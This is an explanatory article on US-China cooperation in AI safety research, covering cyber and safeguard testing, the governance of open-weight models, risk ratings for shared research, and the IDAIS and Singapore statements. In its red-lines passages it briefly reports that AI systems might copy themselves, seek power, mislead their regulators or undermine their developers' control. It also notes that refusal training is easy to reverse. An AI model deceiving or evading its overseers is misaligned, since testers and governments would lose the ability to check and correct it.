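# Technical cooperation on AI safety between Chinese and American researchers, and the governance of open-weight models

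## The two research communities and the models they study

Technical cooperation on AI safety between China and the United States consists of shared research on how advanced AI models could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The research concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Chinese and American companies dominate the development of these models, and their governments treat each other as rivals in the technology. The United States has restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips since October 2022, and the two governments did not hold their first dedicated talks on AI until May 2024. Academics and some companies in the two countries have worked together far more than the governments have.

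*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, parties state shared views or goals and pursue them separately. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union did this when they signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, which affirmed a common intent about the direction of AI but set up no joint work. In collaboration, parties carry out work together, as the American and British safety institutes did when they ran a joint testing exercise. Scholars do not agree on these terms, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge. The distinction still matters because joint work may expose code, data or know-how, while signing a statement exposes very little.

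### What safety research tries to find out

A capability test measures what a model can do, including things its developer doesn't want it to do for the public. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs many such tests. In chemistry and biology, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers compare models with PhD-level experts on writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting failed experiments. In cybersecurity, they have models attack a simulated company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes one such network, "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines on four subnets. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes),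 and the testers average the number of steps it completes.

Such a score does not directly predict real attacks, because the simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. When a model stalls at step 11, the testers also cannot tell from the score alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

A safeguard test checks whether the measures meant to make a model refuse or fail to help with harmful requests work. In 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), together tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the model's safeguards did not block the development of software exploits or offensive cyber operations. Kimi K3 was also far less capable at these tasks than the leading American models. A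 less capable model can have weak safeguards, and a more capable one can have strong safeguards, so a tester who measured only capability or only safeguards would get a misleading picture of the risk.

Verification problems arise when one party has to check another's claim without receiving the thing the claim is about. Suppose an American company tells a Chinese institute that it tested a model for hacking ability before release and found nothing alarming. To check this, the institute would want to test the model itself, which is among the company's most valuable secrets. Testing through the company's public service is a poor substitute, because the institute cannot tell whether it is using the same model the company tested or what filters the service applies. A verification mechanism is a technical procedure that would let the institute check the claim without obtaining the model. Claims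 about how a company trained a model, or on what hardware, raise the same difficulty.

### Who does the work

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Alibaba (the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI (GLM), train large models and let anyone download many of them | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the strongest closed models; OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia have also released models for download |
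| University groups | Tsinghua and Peking universities study model safety and train many of the field's researchers | Berkeley, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon study safety methods and build tests |
| State-linked institutes | Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models and evaluates the risks of frontier models | RAND, which does much of its work for the US government, studies security risks from AI |
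| Non-profit and independent groups | Concordia AI, in Beijing, researches AI safety and connects Chinese and foreign experts | METR measures how long a task models can complete unaided; Epoch AI tracks capabilities; the Safe AI Forum convenes scientists from both countries |
| Government bodies | The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online services; National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts standards and guidance on AI safety | CAISI tests frontier models, Chinese ones included |

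Some work connects organizations in different rows. Epoch AI's list of models credits GLM-4.6 jointly to Z.ai and Tsinghua University, and Carnegie Mellon built ExploitBench, the set of exploit-writing tasks that the two governments' testers used to test Kimi K3.

Chinese and American developers differ most sharply in what they release. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China. Stanford researchers, whose work The Decoder covered in *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, listed more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish high-performing models, including Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Baidu. Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models until the company published its Ernie 4.5 models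 in June 2025. One exception is Qwen3-Max, a model of about a trillion parameters that Alibaba offers only through its own service.

Government testing is more public in the United States. CAISI publishes long reports on single models. It concluded that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any downloadable model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Cyberspace Administration of China urged developers of open models in 2025 to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-affiliated think tank evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks, according to a 2026 article by Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper in The Wire China.

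### Closed and open weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training that determine its output. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. Users can access a closed model only through the developer's service and never receive its weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. People often call such models "open source", though strictly that term implies more than available weights. In *The ATOM Report*, a survey of how widely people use these models, Lambert and Brand (2026) regard "open-weight" as the most precise term.

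A developer cannot recall an open-weight release. It can delete the files from its page, but by then other people hold copies, which they can share and run on private machines where nobody monitors their use. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix newly discovered weaknesses, or withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options.

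Safeguards are weaker in open-weight models for a related reason. Many of a closed model's protections are separate from the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers and staff who watch for abuse. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave these out. The copy does keep the model's training to decline harmful requests, but that training is stored entirely in parameters the user can change, and AISI describes it as often easy to reverse.

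The same access matters a great deal between rivals because, as Loke and Casper stress, researchers anywhere can inspect an open-weight model, evaluate it and check whether it meets a standard, without blind trust or special infrastructure between countries. An American tester can run Kimi on its own computers without asking Moonshot AI, and a Chinese laboratory can do the same with OpenAI's gpt-oss. This largely solves the problem of verifying claims about what a model can do, but not claims about how the developer trained it, which inspecting the weights does not settle. Loke and Casper conclude that open-weight models are a practical place to begin cooperation, and suggest a joint working group that could lead to shared standards for the riskiest releases.

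People also want open weights for ordinary reasons. A hospital or ministry can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to one task, and rely on a version that no supplier will change or retire. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

### Downloads and derived models

Most figures on the popularity of Chinese models come from Hugging Face, an American company that runs the main platform for publishing open-weight models. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads over the preceding year at 41%, the largest of any country. Lambert and Brand counted downloads of only about 1,500 prominent language models. Between November 2023 and March 2026, people downloaded the Chinese models on their list 1.15 billion times and the American ones 723 million times. The Chinese share was therefore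 about 56% of the 2.04 billion downloads they attribute to China, the United States and Europe. The Stanford analysis, which covered August 2024 to August 2025, found only 17.1% for China and 15.8% for the United States.

These shares differ partly because the Chinese lead grew so quickly, and probably also because the counts include different models. Individuals and scattered groups with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads from the platform over the past four years, and including their models in a count lowers every country's share.

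A download is also a weak sign of use. Every request for a model's files counts as a download, so software that fetches the same model every night is counted each time. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers is counted once. The totals leave out ModelScope, another platform for open models, and China blocks Hugging Face. Small models also dominate the totals. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models drew 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. When Lambert and Brand compared large models with others of similar size, downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were far above the norm and those of DeepSeek V3.2 were well below it.

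So the download lead is largely in models too small to worry most safety testers. But there is some evidence that people also use the bigger Chinese models heavily. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese models handled 72.7% of the traffic to the ten most used open models in January 2026.

A derivative model is one that someone makes by further training or adapting a published model. Lambert and Brand found that 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023. Qwen models alone were the base for 69%. People often misstate the 70% figure as the share of all derivatives. The Trivium China Podcast, for example, describes roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face as built on Chinese base models. The share of all existing derivatives must be lower, because many people built on models from Meta (Llama)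 and the French company Mistral in earlier years.

Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026. Constellation Research quotes its count of 151,448 by August, and the Chinese news portal Phoenix reported more than 170,000 from the platform's autumn report (凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026)). Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were over 300,000. The company may be using a broader definition, since Hugging Face's March figure rose above 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

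### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available, found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better, and counted the days since then. The average gap on the index was 8 points. In April, for example, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, and three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

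Epoch's test is lenient, since it counts an open model as having caught up if the model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the simulated re-runs used to represent uncertainty in the scores. If the open model had to have the higher best estimate, the lag would be six months. Epoch adds that the true gap may be wider. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

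AISI measured only cyber capabilities and found a lag of four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. The seven-month figure comes from the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. DeepSeek V4-Pro did noticeably worse on the networks, falling below a seven-month-old Claude model that was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI's earlier internal tests found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

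It is unclear whether the gap will keep narrowing. GLM-5.2 caught up with the closed models of February, but two closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has recorded. AISI does not take GLM-5.2's result as a sign that open models will soon match them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October 2026 that suggests a somewhat longer lag, with GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. 凤凰网 cites a shorter lag of two to five months from Hugging Face's autumn report, based on a composite ranking of general performance.

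The cyber figures are more useful for safety because they measure an ability that people could misuse. AISI sees the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models have those few months to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities may become available to anyone, without the same safeguards.

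## A study of which safety research rivals can share

Unlike tests of a downloaded model, most joint research requires both sides to reveal something, such as code, test questions or details of their hardware, and governments worry about what a rival could do with it. Universities already tell researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and watch for military links, and an American government committee reviews foreign investments that could affect national security. But Bucknall and colleagues found that few of these general rules take account of the technology involved, so a researcher cannot learn from them whether it is riskier to work with a Chinese colleague on watermarks or on hacking tests.

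They try to fill this gap by examining what could go wrong in each kind of safety research. All 22 authors work at Western institutions, so a Chinese group might weigh the same risks differently.

### Four risks

Joint safety research can make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways, because some safety techniques also improve a model's performance. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that would get better ratings. A government that wants to keep such gains to itself has a reason not to share the work. Bucknall and colleagues add that for some projects the danger could be a reason not to do the research even alone.

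Cooperation can also help a country's rival more than the country itself. This matters most to a country that is ahead, or believes it is. The rival may gain from the project's results, or from the expertise and computing power it gets access to during the work.

Some projects would expose secrets unrelated to how AI works. For example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to it, and few governments would share that knowledge with a rival.

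Finally, a partner can use the project to do harm. It might put a backdoor (a secret means of access) into jointly written software, or use shared computers for something the other side never agreed to. Bucknall and colleagues consider these four risks especially relevant to AI safety, but do not claim that they are the only ones.

### Ratings for four kinds of research

They then rate four areas of research on each risk. Their ratings are as follows:

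| | Advances dangerous capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
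| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

These ratings are expert judgements, and the study does not define the points on the scale. The study concludes that verification and protocols are less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols have the lowest ratings and infrastructure the highest, but Bucknall and colleagues do not rank the areas within each pair. They also do not think that rivals should avoid the two harder areas altogether.

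Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a common way to decide when a model is too dangerous. Writing one mostly means agreeing on what both sides already know, so it adds little to anyone's capabilities. The parties do not need access to each other's models, and they can leave out topics that touch on national security. Even a standard for protecting model weights from theft could be limited to general rules, with each developer keeping its own security measures secret.

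The remaining danger is that a country will write international standards to suit itself. A World Trade Organisation agreement requires members to use international standards instead of domestic ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese actors largely pushed some standards through at the International Telecommunication Union, then used this requirement to justify imposing them on foreign companies in China. The researchers regard such misuse as the exception.

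Verification can reveal less than an open-ended investigation, as when an inspector checks whether a company trained its model on one particular dataset instead of finding out all the data it used. The parties can limit what they learn about each other by agreeing beforehand which claims to check. A method for confirming how much computing power went into a training run would probably not help anyone build a better model. The risk is less clear with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, because the proof may reveal properties that the developers did not know about. Existing methods of formal verification are also inadequate for language models.

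Verification has slightly higher ratings for exposing secrets and for allowing harm. Engineers who design a monitoring device for AI chips may need to know a lot about the chips, and an inspector who checks a data centre's computing power may also see how the owner protects the site. Some proposed devices might avoid part of this problem because they would work independently of the chip's design. A dishonest partner could also build a backdoor into a mechanism that let it pretend to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the mechanisms in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also see an advantage in working jointly, since each side is more likely to trust, and therefore use, a mechanism it helped to develop.

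Evaluations measure a model rather than improve it, but testers need techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and these are useful outside the test. Researchers found, for example, that telling language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some models. A good test of a dangerous skill also lets anyone who wants a model to have that skill measure their progress. Tests that concern weapons or hacking can require specialist knowledge that governments keep secret. Researchers do not need such knowledge to test for false or biased answers, or to study common flaws in testing, such as models having already seen the questions during training.

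Infrastructure means the computers, software and organisations that support safety research. A shared computing cluster would let researchers from several countries study models too large for their own machines, but someone could use it to develop a dangerous system. Partners might tamper with it, and building it might require them to disclose details of their existing national facilities. But a country that misused a shared cluster would be more likely to get caught than one that did the same work on its own computers. Shared software could help a rival too, although so much research software already exists that the addition may make little difference.

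The ratings cover broad areas, so they hide some large differences. Inspect, AISI's software for running tests, counts as infrastructure, but Bucknall and colleagues think that sharing such a framework probably exposes nothing sensitive. If two countries both used it, they could understand each other's results better and still keep their most dangerous test questions secret.

### A biological-weapons test and an incident form

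Suppose that Chinese and American scientists want to write a test of whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon. The test would need questions about the steps where a competent person would fail without help, because a model that can answer textbook questions may still be of little use to an attacker. By writing these questions, each side would show the other which steps its experts consider difficult and how they would get past them. This disclosure, which would happen before anyone tested a model, is the most serious problem with the project.

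The scientists would also have to agree on how to get the best answers from a model, and the side that knew less about this would learn more. A weapons programme could use scores on the finished test to guide improvements to its models. The effect on general AI capabilities would be small by comparison. Writing questions together would give neither side much chance to sabotage the other, but running the test together on an unreleased model might create an opportunity, because one side would have to give the other access to the model.

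The two countries could instead write a common form for reporting AI incidents. It might ask for the date, the type of system, what went wrong, who was harmed and how badly. A blank form contains no weapons knowledge and no technique for improving a model, so it helps neither side's developers. One side could still try to define "incident" so that its own companies rarely had to report one. Completed forms are more sensitive, since they may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed. But each country could keep its own reports and exchange only totals or selected cases, and with a common form they would at least be counting the same things.

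The form is much safer to share, but neither government could use it to find out whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. The study does not show which project is better, because Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave the specific benefits of each area to future work. A project with minimal risk may also have minimal value, and a riskier one may be worthwhile if it is the only way to learn about a serious danger. A full comparison would also have to include the possible harm from not cooperating, for example if one country discovered a danger and the other found out too late.

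Later writers have been somewhat more optimistic about evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, cites the study in support of cooperation on certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. It compares this work to Boeing and Airbus collaborating on aviation safety while competing for sales. The word "certain" matters because evaluations include both tests for biased answers and tests for weapons knowledge.

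### Cold War precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union shared some safety technology while preparing for nuclear war with each other. In the early 1960s, the Americans gave the Soviets basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war. Bucknall and colleagues add that early PALs were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

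The United States did not share permissive action links (PALs) with everyone. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American policymakers feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them, which could increase the overall risk. RAND also thinks that cooperation with China and Pakistan suffered because experts had not been in contact earlier, whereas the Americans and Soviets had already been talking.

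The closest precedent for research on verification is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but ratification stalled because they disagreed about how to check compliance. The limits themselves were less of a problem, because both governments had observed this treaty and a related one since 1977 (van der Vink and Paine, 1993, *The Politics of Verification*).

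The two governments decided to try out the measuring methods on real explosions, one in Nevada in August and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Central Asia in September. Scientists from both countries would attend each test and measure the size of the explosion with the techniques each side had proposed. According to a White House statement from the day of the first explosion (Reagan Library, 1988), the Americans considered their own system, CORRTEX, the most accurate way to measure an explosion, and hoped the Soviets would accept its routine use once they had seen it work.

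This required unusual access. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that American and Soviet technicians had been working together since April at one of the most sensitive American defence sites. The treaty was ratified in 1990. In the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the leader of the Soviet technical team recalls that the main result for him was the chance to get to know the American physicists, rather than the measuring procedures.

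The Open Skies Treaty shows how rivals can allow inspection while limiting what the inspectors learn. Its members agreed to let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that AI verification could work similarly, with the parties deciding in advance what a check may reveal.

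These successes may not carry over to AI. In *Great Power Cooperation and Nuclear Risk Management*, the American research organisation CNA looked at three Cold War cases, including President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal. It found that rivals are more likely to start and keep up cooperation on nuclear risk when they do not care who gains more, when policymakers think far ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. Washington and Beijing care a great deal about who is ahead in AI. Methods for checking how a company used its computers are also at an early stage, so cheating would be easier to hide than a nuclear explosion.

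### What Chinese and American documents agree on

Even safe cooperation will not get far if the two sides disagree about what the problems are. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for agreement in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents they collected in April 2024. Saad Siddiqui is a lead author of both this comparison and the study of the four risks, so the two are not fully independent.

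The documents include regulations, technical standards, draft laws by Chinese scholars, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations because they wanted to know what institutions in each country tell audiences at home. Researchers read the documents in their original languages, picked out 430 passages, and labelled each by the risk or governance method it discussed. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. They called agreement strong if nearly all the material matched, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it showed different views.

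| Agreement | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and other interested groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias and discrimination; systems that are hard to explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) |
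| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes and test beds |

On risks, the two sides agree most about fairly ordinary product safety and only moderately about dangerous capabilities. A joint test of those capabilities would be difficult to design because the two sides have approached them differently. In American documents, the question is how much more a model would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon than an internet search would. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, tested models on hazardous chemicals but initially treated the subject as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The American approach requires a tester to estimate how useful an answer would be to an attacker, while the academy's initial approach only requires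 checking whether the model gave a forbidden answer.

Chinese interest in weapons risks was also less settled. TC260 mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons in a 2024 version of its safety standard but removed the passage from a later draft. The American documents contained much more about models that copy themselves or evade human control, and about AI that is good at persuading people. Both sides, however, worried about the theft of model weights and the use of AI to write malicious software.

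All of this describes early 2024, and the American side has changed a great deal since. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the Trump administration has rescinded. The corporate documents are also unevenly split, with 13 from China and only three from the United States. Chinese testing has changed as well. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the AI Frontiers project's observation that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations have come closer to American and British ones.

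Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss which dangerous capabilities to test for and where to set red lines, while technical standards bodies deal with the reliability of commercial products. This is consistent with the higher risk ratings for evaluations, because officials can agree that every powerful model needs a biological-weapons test, and on what result should cause alarm, without showing each other the questions. The four risks of such an agreement are closer to those of a protocol than to those of a joint evaluation.

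### The technology-leak objection

Some critics of cooperation doubt that safety research can be separated from the rest of AI research. RAND made this objection in a commentary a few months before the study by Bucknall and colleagues. A company can use RLHF to train a model to support freedom and equality or to support Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking ability can be used to train a model to hack better. Research on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has in a few cases led to more efficient designs. Those designs did not make models safer, but they are valuable to Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips.

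A safety technique can also create risks when it works as intended. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. If China's military had more reliable AI, it might use AI in more places, including some where the remaining errors could start a crisis.

One objection is that China's excellent researchers will discover most of these things themselves. RAND sees some truth in this but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress speeds up. That argument applies mainly to unpublished work. RLHF is already public, and Chinese and American scientists coauthor AI research more often than those of any other two countries. A government that wanted to keep every useful safety idea from China would therefore have to restrict far more than official exchanges.

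Earlier nuclear exchanges with China give some support to both sides of the argument. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes a Chinese delegation's visit to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in July 1978. One visitor, Yang Fujia, gave a talk about analysing an ancient sword. Few people, even in China, knew that he also had ties to the country's weapons programme. A few months later Harold Agnew, who had hosted the delegation as the laboratory's director, told a Chinese physicist at a dinner that he was interested in defence science. Agnew did not know that the physicist had led the experimental work on China's atomic bomb. These encounters suggest that checking partners' identities may not reveal their ties to weapons work.

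The Americans also benefited from the contacts. Agnew later became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site, and brought home rock samples that American scientists wanted for their seismic work. Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, rejects the common American belief that China built its weapons mainly by copying and stealing. He credits cooperation with helping China develop a modern nuclear regulator and better protect its nuclear materials. His account cannot prove that the exchanges gave no help to the weapons programme, but it shows that extensive contact was possible while the laboratory kept its classified areas closed.

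RAND also supports continued contact with China, but recommends avoiding technical subjects and discussing risk-management rules, red lines, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. It expects the Americans to have something to gain from discussing incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time already required some form of it. Bucknall and colleagues also consider most of these topics low-risk. The two disagree about verification, which is too technical under RAND's advice but which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. Its suitability depends largely on whether engineers can design a check together without revealing more than they agreed to.

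## Joint statements and research agendas signed by scientists from both countries

RAND recommended that Americans talk to China about red lines and incident reporting. Scientists from both countries have done so since October 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and they draft and sign a joint statement at each meeting. Its founders are Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Safe AI Forum now organises the series with local partners, which have included the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Oxford University.

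The meetings are between China and the West in general more than between China and the United States. None of the five has been held in the United States. Bengio works in Canada, as does Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who signed three of the first four statements listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The Americans include Russell, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT. The Chinese signatories include Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua who studies AI governance, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

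Few signatories work for the companies that build the models. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun signed in Shanghai. The only employee of a leading American developer on the first four lists is Samuel Bowman of Anthropic. Nobody signed as an employee of OpenAI, Google, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

### From red lines to verification and defence

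| Meeting | Main concern | Some specific requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse of AI and loss of human control | Registration of powerful models; independent audits; a way to shut down dangerous systems |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five things no AI system should do | Registration of large training runs; access to world markets only for countries that meet common standards |
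| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good | Emergency plans; safety cases; funds for verification research |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Safety evaluations; red lines that outsiders can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Attacks by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors | Tests before release; filtered training data; screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

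The Ditchley Park statement was mostly a warning, but it already included some concrete proposals. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, the Berkeley centre that Russell founded, contains the full text. The signatories wanted governments to be able to shut down every copy of any system that crossed a red line. Nobody can do that to an open-weight model, but the signatories also wanted developers to register open-source copies and derivatives of powerful models, which would at least help governments find some of them.

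IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the scientists wrote in Beijing, sets out five red lines. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or act to increase its power unduly. None should substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things, because that would make tests for the other four red lines unreliable.

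A tester could not apply these rules as written because the signatories did not define "substantially" or "unduly" and, as they acknowledged, researchers still had to develop methods for testing the red lines. They wanted developers to demonstrate that a system would not cross a red line, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. The World Economic Forum (2025) later proposed similar limits on AI behaviour and noted the resemblance to the Beijing statement.

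The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), has the most detail on verification. It describes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a more capable model would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. The signatories did not think tests alone could provide this assurance, because tests give only a rough understanding of a model.

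A government would then need a way to check the safety case. The signatories wanted research on methods for confirming a developer's test results and checking that the promised safeguards were in place, without exposing confidential information. Governments might later use such methods to check one another's declarations of large training runs. The signatories mentioned independent audits, logging software, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted many governments and philanthropists to pay for this research so that no single funder could control it. They also wanted international teams to look for weaknesses in the results.

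The signatories at the Shanghai meeting treated deception by AI systems as a current risk, writing that some systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' attempts to control them. They called for an international body to coordinate standards and verification for red lines.

The London statement is about how people might misuse AI. Its signatories predicted that non-state actors with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, by the spring of 2027, and that some damage was now likely. They mainly wanted to limit the harm from systems that could already do much of the work of a serious cyberattack, whereas the Beijing signatories had wanted no system to be capable of one.

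Two of the London requests concern open-weight models, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Governments and developers would agree on a level of hacking ability above which a developer must test a model before release and, if necessary, delay it. They would write this into a legal agreement rather than rely on voluntary promises. The delay would give defenders time to fix weaknesses, which matters most for open-weight releases.

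The other request is for developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of training data. Filtering is harder to undo than a model's training to refuse harmful requests, although a determined user could still teach the model the missing material. The signatories therefore did not regard filtering as a lasting solution on its own, and wanted governments to help protect the most worrying data on pathogens.

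Much of this would be coordination, since the signatories wanted each leading country to build its own capacity to test models. They also wanted countries to share signs of AI-enabled attacks and coordinate the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Unlike the Venice signatories, they did not ask governments to verify one another's claims about AI, perhaps because a threat from terrorists and criminals gives Washington and Beijing a reason to work together even if neither can check what the other is doing.

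### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government hosted a broader attempt to agree on research priorities for AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference there on 26 April 2025, attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. It combines proposals from earlier research plans, including those of AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and went through several revisions after participants commented. It aims to include points of broad agreement, so a priority that only one side cared about might have been left out.

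The agenda has three parts. Risk assessment covers measuring dangers, which developers need to do before they can decide whether to build or release a system. Development covers ways to build a trustworthy and secure system. Control covers monitoring a system after deployment and intervening when something goes wrong. The idea is that each part may catch problems that another misses.

A second conference in May 2026 added a fourth part, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. Resilience includes repairing vulnerable software faster, responding to incidents, and screening DNA orders. It is especially relevant to open-weight models, where prevention is hardest.

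Five of the 14 members of the new edition's steering committee are affiliated with Chinese institutions, including Yao, Zhang and the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and four with American ones. One of the three lead writers works for Concordia AI in Beijing. The contributors include employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Far more of the companies that build frontier models had employees contribute to the Singapore agenda than to the first four IDAIS statements.

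The writers think that rivals can share much of what they learn about managing risks, at least when it does not involve sensitive intellectual property. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem, because the risks cross borders. Its suggestions include:

- retraining a model for harmful purposes before release, to see what an attacker could make it do;
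- filtering dangerous material out of training data;
- "unlearning", which means removing a dangerous ability from a trained model, ideally in a way that resists retraining;
- tracing where a harmful model came from.

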